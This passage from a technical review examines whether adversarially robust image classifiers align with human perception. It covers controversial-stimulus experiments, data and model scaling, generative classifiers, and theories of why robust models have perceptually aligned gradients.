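Two of their findings do not follow from the definition, however. First, networks became insensitive to meaningful changes beyond the range they had trained on. Those trained with budgets below 0.1 were already worse than a standard network at noticing the altered digits, and one trained at 0.2 was worse on changes of 0.3 and above. Second, the experiment revealed "overly robust" features, which predict the label and survive large perturbations but do not define the category for people. In MNIST, the number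 of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, and it survives changes of 0.4, but a 1 drawn thickly, with many bright pixels, is still a 1. Rotating and shifting the digits during training made networks rely less on such features, although those trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than a standard network did.

### Controversial images of digits and small photographs

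Altered digits test one network at a time. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, compared networks directly, using controversial stimuli that they made by adjusting the pixels of random noise. For two networks A and B and two categories a and b, they maximised the smallest of four numbers:

$$\min\{\,p_A(a|x),\; 1-p_A(b|x),\; p_B(b|x),\; 1-p_B(a|x)\,\}$$

The score is high only if A detects a but not b, and B detects b but not a. Participants then rated the likelihood that each of the ten categories was present, from 0 to 100%. They could give several categories a high rating, or none.

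The researchers correlated each network's probabilities with these ratings. For CIFAR-10, they showed 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary test images to 60 people, in two replications with different sets of controversial images. The supplement of Golan and colleagues gives the following correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| CIFAR-10 network | Controversial images | Ordinary test images |
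|---|---|---|
| Robust, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 0.340 | 0.696 |
| Robust, ℓ2 budget 1.0 | 0.337 | 0.622 |
| Standard VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 0.166 | 0.894 |
| Standard Wide-ResNet | 0.162 | 0.795 |
| Standard predictive coding network | 0.208 | 0.812 |
| Hybrid of classifier and generative model | 0.351 | 0.827 |

The robust networks matched people much better than the standard networks did on the controversial images, but less well on ordinary test images. This was probably in large part because they made more mistakes on the ordinary images, with error rates of 13% and 18%, compared with 4% to 7% for the standard networks.

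The results for MNIST were less consistent. The ℓ2-robust network reached 0.565 on controversial digits, but the ℓ∞-robust network reached only 0.459, within the range of the standard networks (0.434 to 0.498). No network in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

As Reznik and colleagues summarise these experiments, people tended to agree with the robust network when it was compared with a standard one. When two robust networks were compared, the images were often unrecognisable. In pilot tests for the CIFAR-10 experiment, some participants rated everything but the natural photographs at zero, so the instructions had to say that every image contained hints of at least one category. A network that confidently classifies something that looks like noise as a horse clearly differs from a person. But this is only indirect evidence about the boundary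 between horses and cats, because classifiers learn to distinguish horses from cats, not from noise.

### Controversial images at ImageNet scale

Reznik and colleagues wanted images that people could classify, so they searched the outputs of the image generator BigGAN instead of all possible pixel patterns. BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a choice of category into a picture. They let it blend two categories, which added two more numbers to the search.

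The experiment used four robust ImageNet classifiers, two of them convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). All four were trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each pair of classifiers and each pair of categories, an evolutionary algorithm drew 22 sets of numbers at a time, scored the resulting pictures by how strongly each classifier favoured its assigned category, and shifted its next draws towards the higher-scoring ones. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not distort it.

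The eight categories were four kinds of animal, such as lion and golden retriever, and four kinds of vehicle, such as race car and container ship. Keeping the three most controversial images for each of the 56 ordered pairs of categories and each of the six pairs of classifiers gave 1,008 images. Sixty people judged 168 images each, so each image got ten judgments. They chose between the two target categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

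| Classifier | Agreement with people on images that targeted it |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

The majority vote of the other nine participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. On images that all ten people classified the same way, the four classifiers agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, agreement was 48.0% to 52.6%. On a measure that also accounted for confidence, the two convolutional networks corresponded weakly with people, while the transformers' correspondence was indistinguishable from chance.

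### Why the four classifiers average 50%

These figures are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they appear, because the four scores must average 50% whatever people see. Each choice matches exactly one of the two targeted classifiers, and each classifier took part in the same number of images. The same arithmetic limits the results for unanimous and confident judgements. Four classifiers that differed from people on only one image in a million would also average 50% if the search could find those rare images.

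Reznik and colleagues used simulated participants to show that the design could have produced a clear winner. When the simulated choices followed one classifier's preferences, with realistic variation between participants, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images that targeted it. If one of the four classifiers had scored 86% with real participants, the other three would have averaged about 38%. Instead, people divided their choices almost evenly. Even in the most lopsided pair, they sided with one classifier 57.9% of the time and the other 42.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

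The simulation is good evidence against the objection that the method forces every classifier to 50%. However, the average is still uninformative, and the simulation cannot show how common such disagreements are among ordinary images. The experiment does show that no classifier in this set was much more human-like than the others, and that each one confidently misclassifies images that ten out of ten people agree on.

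### Classifiers that the search did not target

This constraint does not apply when a classifier judges images designed to make two other classifiers disagree, because it can then agree with people on all of the images or none. On these images, the original four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested another 17 robust models from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. These models agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, with a mean of 67.3%. Two participants who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time, 14 percentage points above that mean (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0).

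This is the better evidence for misalignment. The 17 models also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. Models trained to resist the same kind of perturbation apparently did not end up with similar category boundaries, though they should have if robustness to small perturbations determined where those boundaries fall. The argument from local constraint predicts this result.

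The size of the gap depends on how the researchers chose the images. They selected images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and a third classifier with similar training may well be more likely to fail on those than on ordinary photographs. Human agreement would also have been lower if they had selected images on which two particular people disagreed, but they did not. Reznik and colleagues note that people may have individual blind spots too, but researchers cannot easily search a person for them. Part of the drop from untargeted to targeted images seems to come from quirks of individual classifiers, in line with earlier findings on model metamers.

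The experiment's main gap is its lack of standard networks. All 21 classifiers were robust, so the results cannot show whether robust training raised agreement with people, lowered it or left it unchanged. A score of 67.3% would be a considerable improvement if standard networks scored 55% on the same images, but a slight loss if they scored 70%.

Across the 17 additional models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between agreement with people and robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy or model size. They infer that we shouldn't expect further progress on the RobustBench leaderboard to improve this kind of alignment by itself. But these models all correctly classified between 42% and 64% of images under a strong PGD attack, and they differed in architecture, data and training method. The lack of a trend among them is therefore weak evidence about how robust networks differ from standard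 ones, which misclassify almost every attacked image. Golan and colleagues included both kinds, and the robust networks were clearly closer to people on controversial CIFAR-10 images.

The title of the 2026 paper, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, is therefore well supported, since a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute an entailment. The stronger claim that robust training does nothing for categorisation has not been tested at this scale, and neither have other norms and budgets. To test that claim, researchers could run standard versions of the same architectures on the 1,008 images and compare their scores with those of the 17 untargeted robust models. This would need no new participants, because Reznik and colleagues have released their images and all the responses.

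## The view that scale, diverse data or generative training does it better

Adversarial training changes how a network learns from a fixed set of photographs. Other researchers have instead changed the number and variety of images, the size of the network, or the task, so that the network learns to generate images as well as label them. If these networks match people at least as closely as robust ones do, human-like vision does not depend on adversarial training.

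### More training images

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. Five sets were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The other twelve used changes such as noise, blur and rotation. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain, and then chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. They gave 85,120 responses in total.

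Most of the models were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but twelve were trained on between 14 million and 940 million. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports that people average 72% accuracy on this benchmark and an error consistency of 0.43 with one another. Some of the models scored as follows.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
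|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| BiT-M ResNet-50 | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Robust ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget 3 | 1.3 million | 53.0% | 0.239 |
| Robust ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget 5 | 1.3 million | 50.1% | 0.240 |

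Larger training sets largely closed the accuracy gap between models and people, and the best models did better than people on most of the 17 sets. The match between model and human errors improved less. More accurate models made more human-like errors on five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images, and images with conflicting shape and texture) but not on the other twelve. Noisy Student's score is low partly because a model that makes far fewer errors than people cannot share most of theirs.

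Training data affected errors more than architecture did. On edge drawings, two architectures trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, had an error consistency of 0.68. Two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of it with altered textures, had an error consistency of only 0.10. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts. If so, more varied images should help by making those shortcuts less reliable.

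CLIP's success could not be traced to any single ingredient. Noisy Student had learned from a comparable number of images, but its errors were much less human-like. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with CLIP's answers as the labels did not help, and neither did using CLIP's own training method on a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer.

The adversarially trained networks complicate the case for data. As the perturbation budget used in training rose from 0 to 0.5, 1, 3 and 5, their error consistency with people rose from 0.178 to 0.203, 0.224, 0.239 and 0.240. The most robust network, trained on 1.3 million images, matched a ResNet-50 trained on 14 million. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the other standard ResNet-50 in the table scored 0.208. But accuracy cannot explain the gain, since the robust networks became less accurate and moved further from people's 72%, which would tend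 to lower error consistency. However, stronger adversarial training also made networks more vulnerable to ordinary distortions.

### Bigger models and judgements of similarity

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) introduced ViT-22B, which was more than five times the size of the largest comparable vision transformer before it. The paper reported that ViT-22B came closer than any earlier model to human shape bias, the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture when the two conflict. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) lists a version trained on 4 billion images with a shape bias of 87%, an accuracy of 80% and an error consistency of 0.26. This version was more accurate than people on the altered images, but its errors were no more human-like than those of the much smaller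 CLIP.

Error consistency reveals little about which objects a network treats as alike. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, studied this using 1.46 million human answers to an odd-one-out task. Each participant had seen pictures of three different objects and chosen the one least like the other two. For a network, the researchers measured the similarity between each pair of representations:

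$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

The network's odd one out is the image left out of the most similar pair. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. The best possible score is about 67% because people don't always agree with each other. For example, they agree on the odd one out among a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not among a knife, a table and a candelabra.

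Scaling up ImageNet models did not improve their agreement with humans on this task. Across all models, human agreement had almost no correlation with ImageNet accuracy (r = 0.10) or the number of parameters. Different architectures trained with the same loss scored about the same, but the scores of ResNet-50s varied substantially with the training loss.

Varied data did help, most clearly after the researchers fitted a linear transformation of each representation to some of the human answers and tested it on other images. Models trained on images with text, or on one very large labelled collection, then reached 60% to 61.5%. A model fitted directly to the human answers, which cannot process new images, reached 64%. The image-text models scored similarly even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more images alone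 will close the gap. The fitted scores also slightly overstate the networks' alignment with people, because the transformation itself was trained on human answers. A network can score well if its representation contains the information needed to predict those answers, even if it does not organise objects by that information.

This task measures something different from sensitivity to small distortions. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) points out that randomly chosen triplets mostly test broad categories, and *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) extends the research to finer distinctions. Earlier studies reviewed by Muttenthaler and colleagues found that when people instead compare distorted copies of one image, the middle layers of small networks match their judgments best. A larger or more varied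 training set could therefore improve alignment with one kind of similarity judgment and not the other.

Other measures also show no gain from scale. Qian and colleagues found that larger training sets did not raise decision variable correlation with monkey recordings. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that the size of the language model in vision-language models does not predict shape bias.

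### Image generators used as classifiers

A generative model has to account for the whole image, so it cannot rely on just a few patterns that happen to predict the label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that the model therefore learns the object's defining features along with any shortcuts, and then weighs them by how consistently they occur with the label.

Jaini and colleagues tested this idea on the same 17 image sets by turning text-to-image generators into classifiers. For a diffusion model, they added noise to the test image and had the model reconstruct it once for each category, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The classifier's answer was the category with the smallest average reconstruction error:

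$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[\,w_t\,\|x - \tilde{x}_\theta(x_t, y, t)\|_2^2\,\big]$$

Here x_t is the image x with noise ε added at level t, x̃ is the reconstruction, and w_t is the weight given to noise level t. A small error means the category makes the image probable. If all categories are equally likely in advance, then by Bayes' theorem the category with the smallest error is the most probable given the image.

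Google's Imagen, one of the generators, reached a shape bias of 99%, compared with 96% for people, and an error consistency of 0.31, then the highest on record. The generators could also reconstruct the rabbit-duck drawing as either animal, each facing the way people see it. But these models differed from ordinary classifiers in size, training data and use of language as well as in their objective. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, a 2025 study of another type of generator, cautions that findings from diffusion models may not apply to all generative classifiers.

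Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation for Imagen's score. The version of Imagen in the experiment shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They tested OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an ordinary CLIP-type classifier, on images shrunk the same way and, separately, on blurred images, without retraining it.

| Viewer | Accuracy | Shape bias | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
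| People | 72% | 96% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 71% | 99% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 69% | 93% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 58% | 92% | 0.23 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 78% | 60% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 | 75% | 91% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 72% | 96% | 0.37 |

People also lose fine detail when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. Wolff and colleagues built a filter from older measurements of human contrast sensitivity at that duration, and it raised OpenCLIP's error consistency to 0.365. This is their most convincing evidence because the sensitivity measurements came from elsewhere, whereas they had used the benchmark itself to choose the best amount of blur. Part of the gain may come from the drop in accuracy, since blurring brought OpenCLIP down to the human level, where higher error consistency is possible. But Stable Diffusion's score shows that matching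 human accuracy is not enough.

Stable Diffusion and Parti both had a shape bias above 90% on enlarged images (512 by 512 and 256 by 256 pixels, respectively), so shrinking the images cannot fully explain the shape bias of generative classifiers. But their error consistency was no better than that of OpenCLIP on unaltered images. Generative training may therefore give networks a human-like preference for shape, but these comparisons provide little evidence that it makes their errors more human-like.

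### Mixing generative and discriminative training

To isolate the training objective, researchers need to vary it while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, did this with joint energy-based models, which use a single set of category scores for both tasks. If f(x)[y] is the score for category y, then

$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)[y']}}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_{y} e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}$$

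The first expression is an ordinary classifier. The second gives an image a high probability when its scores are high overall, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training rescales the two log-probabilities to have comparable influence, then maximises their weighted sum, with weight α on the generative term and 1 − α on the discriminative one.

Nobody can compute Z directly, so the network learns p(x) by comparing real images with ones it generates. To generate an image, it starts from a stored sample and takes 20 noisy gradient steps towards inputs to which it assigns higher probability. Training then updates the parameters to make the real images more probable and the generated ones less probable. Adversarial training also adjusts inputs through repeated gradient steps while the network learns, but it does so to cause errors rather than to produce probable images.

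Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 models for each dataset, varying α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and compared them with people on six benchmarks. The human data covered the similarity of distorted image patches, the glossiness of computer-generated surfaces, the spread of labels people give to ambiguous CIFAR-10 images, errors on distorted photographs, choices between shape and texture, and the parts of a photograph that people click on as useful for recognising the object. Alignment never peaked at an α of 0 or 1. It peaked at about 0.3 for the clicks, at 0.8 for the spread of labels, and mostly between 0.5 and 0.6 for the other four benchmarks.

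The fact that all six benchmarks had their best setting between the two extremes is weaker evidence for a mixture than it seems. Nine of the 11 settings lie between the extremes, so if the best setting on each benchmark were random, this would happen about 30% of the time. A model with α = 1 also learns without labels, which puts it at a disadvantage in naming objects. Shape bias alone kept rising with α, and the best setting for that benchmark was in the middle because the researchers also counted accuracy. The better evidence for a mixture is that four quite different benchmarks peaked at similar settings.

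Results on the gloss benchmark show why comparisons of generative and discriminative training should use the same architecture. An earlier study found that a generative model predicted people's judgements of gloss better than a standard classifier did. Among models with the same architecture, the purely discriminative one beat the purely generative one, and an equal mixture of the two beat both models from the earlier study.

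The mixed models' errors were still less human-like than those of Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which had learned from far more varied data. But there is some evidence that mixed training can compete with adversarial training. In Golan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the hybrid of a classifier and a generative model matched human judgments about as well as the robust networks did on controversial images, and better on ordinary ones.

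### The limits of scale under attack

None of the 17 image sets contains perturbations designed to fool a network, so a network can do well on all of them and remain easy to attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that networks which match people on many tasks still typically fail under attacks that people withstand. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers had reached almost 100% accuracy on unaltered images, while the best robust ones classified about 71% correctly under an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255.

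They asked whether scale could close this gap if every network also received adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, and fitted a formula for the loss. With training images of perfect quality, it reduces to

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Guided by these estimates, they trained a network that reached a record 73.71% under AutoAttack. The formula also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

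To find out what sets the limit, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the images, and an image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this test, 727 images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently produced a picture of something else.

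If people got all the remaining test images right, their overall accuracy would be about 90.5%, very close to the predicted limit for networks. The match is suggestive, but it depends on that assumption and on three labellers who knew the project. The estimate for people also doesn't cover attacks designed for human vision. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, which still leaves a gap of 17 percentage points.

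These photographs add evidence for Tramèr and colleagues' argument that a fixed pixel budget can permit changes that matter to people. The problem affects about 7% of a standard test set at a commonly used budget.

### Whether the approaches compete

Adversarial training uses computing power that could otherwise go to a larger network or more images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the ten-step attack common on CIFAR-10 makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. Scale and adversarial training may still complement each other. In the ResNet-50 comparisons, more data improved accuracy on distorted images while adversarial training reduced it, and both could make errors more human-like. It is unclear whether the gains in human-likeness add up, because they may come from the same change in what the network learns.

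Studies of scaled-up robust networks leave open whether scale or diverse data aligns representations with human ones better than adversarial training does. Bartoldson and colleagues combined scale with adversarial training but measured success by accuracy under attack, and their extra images all imitated CIFAR-10. Reznik and colleagues measured agreement with people, but their 17 additional robust models differed in much more than size. A cleaner test would train one architecture on a small dataset and on a varied one, each with and without adversarial training, and compare all four networks with the same human responses. Robust versions of CLIP already combine image-text data with adversarial training.

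Such a test would also need blurred images as a control. Blurring the test images raised OpenCLIP's error consistency with people by 0.09, while the strongest adversarial training raised ResNet-50's by 0.06. Wolff and colleagues note that more robust networks tend to rely on coarser detail, so robustness and blurring may increase resemblance to people partly for the same reason.

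## Why the gradients of robust models look meaningful

The gradients of robust networks were the first sign that these networks might have learned human-like features. The gradients are good evidence of this only if no simpler cause would make them look meaningful. Researchers have proposed several such causes, and some have tried to produce meaningful gradients without adversarial training.

### What counts as a meaningful gradient

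A network has perceptually aligned gradients if following its input gradients changes an image in ways that people recognise as meaningful. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that researchers use the term for related but different effects. Some mean that the gradient, displayed as an image, highlights the relevant parts of an object. Others mean that repeatedly changing an image along the gradient turns it into a recognisable member of another category. A gradient could highlight a cat just by tracing its outline, but turning the cat into a dog takes some information about dogs.

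Most studies judge the effect by eye. Researchers run a targeted attack, which pushes the image towards a chosen category, allowing changes large enough to see, and then inspect the result. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) defend this practice in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, arguing that there are countless good ways to make an image look more like a dog, so no single gradient is the correct one.

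Other studies use numerical measures that don't require a person to look at the gradients. One measure is how closely the gradient resembles the input image. Another is how well the strength of the gradient at each pixel matches the edges in the photograph. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a correlation of about +0.56 for robust networks and −0.45 for standard ones, although both kinds of gradient highlight the same object. Srinivas and colleagues compare the gradient with that of an image generator using LPIPS, a similarity score based on the activations of another network. LPIPS matches human judgements of image similarity fairly well.

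### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, began with a linear classifier for two categories. It multiplies each pixel value in x by a weight in z, adds up the results, and chooses a category according to the sign of the sum. Its gradient is z for every image. The distance from an image to the nearest point where the answer changes is

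$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\delta|$$

where δ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Take an image with only two pixels, x = (3, 4), which has length 5. If the weights are (4, −2), the sum is 4 and the distance is about 0.9. If the weights are (3, 4), the same as the image, the sum is 25 and the distance is 5, the largest possible. A linear classifier is therefore most robust on an image when its gradient looks like that image. This is pure geometry, and it would hold equally well for patterns of random noise, which people do not sort into categories at all.

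Etmann and colleagues call the quantity |⟨x, g⟩|/‖g‖ the alignment of a gradient g with the image x. For a common type of neural network, they proved that

$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \alpha^{\dagger}(x) + \frac{|\beta^{\dagger}|}{\|g^{\dagger}\|}$$

Here ρ̃ estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the network as linear near x. The vector g† is the gradient of the difference between the highest category score and the score of the closest competing category, and α† is the alignment of g† with the image. The last term comes from the network's biases, the constants it adds to its weighted sums. When that term is small, a network can be robust only if its gradient resembles the image.

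To test this, Etmann and colleagues trained seven versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 16 small networks on MNIST. They made the networks robust by penalising large loss gradients, without using adversarial examples. The more robust networks had higher median alignment, although on MNIST the increase eventually levelled off. Within a single MNIST network, images further from the decision boundary had more aligned gradients. Within a single ImageNet network there was no visible correlation, which they attribute to the network being far from linear. The geometry may explain part of the average trend, but it explains little about the alignment for any particular photograph.

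The theory is also only about how closely the gradient resembles the input image. It can explain why a robust network's gradient for a photograph of a cat contains the cat's outline, but not why changing the photograph along the gradient for "dog" adds a dog's features.

### Smoothing and weak adversarial training

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, obtained those features without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's output f(x) with its average over many noisy copies of the image:

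$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the parts of the gradient that vary erratically between noisy copies of the image tend to cancel out. Smoothing also provably keeps the prediction the same within some ℓ2 distance of the image.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise. At each step of a targeted attack, they averaged the gradients from 20 noisy copies of the image, and they allowed the image to change by an ℓ2 distance of up to 40. The resulting images looked like the target category, much as they did with an adversarially trained network, while a standard network produced only a grainy version of the original. The attack tended to produce a single object when the smoothing noise was high and to scatter parts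 of the object across the picture when it was low. Even the better images often lacked overall coherence. In one, for example, a solar dish was made up of several overlapping dishes.

Adversarial training is therefore not necessary for meaningful gradients. Robustness might still be necessary, since smoothed networks are robust too. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) studied how much robustness is needed by training CIFAR-10 networks with different ℓ∞ budgets and attacking them with ten steps of PGD.

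| Training budget | Accuracy without attack | Under attack, budget 4/255 | Under attack, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 90.9% | 0.01% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

Judged by eye, the gradients followed the image in all four adversarially trained networks, including the one trained with a budget of 1/255. Attacks with a budget of 32/255 often produced images that resembled another category, such as a frog that became a deer. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) cites these results as evidence that aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness. This holds at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, where the most weakly trained network was right less than 5% of the time. But under a smaller attack it was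 right 34% of the time, while the standard network almost always failed. The experiment shows that a little robustness is enough to make gradients look meaningful, but it does not show that they can look meaningful without any.

### Insensitivity to unnatural changes

Srinivas and colleagues base their explanation on the manifold, the thin surface that natural images are thought to form. At any photograph, some small changes lead along this surface to other natural images, and others, such as most pixel noise, lead off it. A gradient g has a part in each kind of direction. If P keeps only the part along the surface, then for very small random noise u,

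$$\frac{\|g - Pg\|^2}{\|g\|^2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

where u_off is the part of the noise that leads off the surface. The left side is the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface, and the right side is the share of the network's response to noise that comes from those directions. Suppose the part of the gradient along the surface has length 3 and the part off it has length 4. Both shares are then 16/25, or 64%. If training cuts the second length to 1 and leaves the first alone, both fall to 10%.

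This equality holds almost by definition, because the gradient determines how a network responds to tiny changes. It is harder to explain why robust training, which penalises sensitivity in every direction alike, would reduce one part of the gradient more than the other. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell categories apart, so losing it reduces accuracy, but the network can lose sensitivity to unnatural changes without becoming less accurate on the training images. They support this with experiments and acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

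They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods at increasing strengths, and used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate the surface. With stronger training, sensitivity to unnatural changes fell steadily. Sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant at first, and when it fell, accuracy fell steeply too.

They then compared each network's gradients with the score of a diffusion model. The score, ∇ₓ log p(x|y), is the direction in which image x most quickly becomes more probable as a member of category y. It is calculated as (D(x, σ) − x)/σ², where D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of an image x with noise of level σ. The similarity between the gradients and the score rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level, and then declined. Low-resolution ImageNet images gave the same pattern. The decline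 is evidence that meaningful gradients are linked to a particular kind of insensitivity, not simply to greater robustness.

Srinivas and colleagues also proved that the gradients of the best possible classifier point only along the "signal", the parts of an image that are statistically related to its label. In one test, they added the letter A to images of MNIST digits in a way that carried no information about the label. A robust network's sensitivity to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, was much lower than a standard network's.

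However, a pattern can help predict a label even if people don't use it. In the horse and zebra classifier of Santurkar and colleagues, blue sky apparently helped to predict "horse". A gradient that makes the sky bluer follows the signal and leads to another natural image, but it doesn't turn a zebra into a horse. Srinivas and colleagues note that when a dataset has many varied categories, even the background may carry information about the label. The whole image then counts as signal, and the theory no longer predicts which parts the gradient should highlight.

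Later research treats the account as plausible but unproven. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) suggests it may explain why attackers can reconstruct private training images more easily from robust networks, whose gradients generally contain more recognisable structure.

### Training for aligned gradients

If meaningful gradients and robustness have a common cause, training for one should produce the other. Ganz and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the ordinary classification loss:

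$$L = L_{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{c}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f(x)_c,\; g(x,c)\big)\Big]$$

The new term rewards the network when the gradient of its score for each category c points in the same direction as a target gradient g(x, c). The network never trains on perturbed images. Since no one knows the correct target gradients, Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three point from the training image towards a representative of the category, which is one arbitrary photograph, the average of all the category's photographs, or the photograph closest to x in pixel distance. The fourth comes from a diffusion model, and subtracts its score for images in general from its score for images of the category:

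$$\nabla \log p(c|x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t|c) - \nabla \log p(x_t)$$

Here x_t is a noisy version of the training image. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gave the following results under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Accuracy without attack | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one photograph | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the category average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
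| Gradients towards the nearest photograph | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, training with the diffusion targets gave 66.0% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, against 46.3% for the better of the two adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-100, the diffusion targets gave 29.3%, against 30.5% for adversarial training. Giving the new term more weight made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust. These figures come from AutoAttack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain them.

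Ganz and colleagues conclude that the link between aligned gradients and robustness runs in both directions. Their results with the simplest target suggest that human-like features do not explain this link. Under that target, the gradient of each category's score always points towards one fixed photograph, so the score can depend only on the pixel distance to that photograph. A network that fully met the target would classify images by comparing them pixel by pixel with ten fixed photographs, unlike human vision. Yet training a ResNet-18 towards it produced most of the ℓ2 robustness that the diffusion targets did. With a vision transformer, however, the three simple targets gave only 14% to 15% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, while the diffusion targets gave 61.0%.

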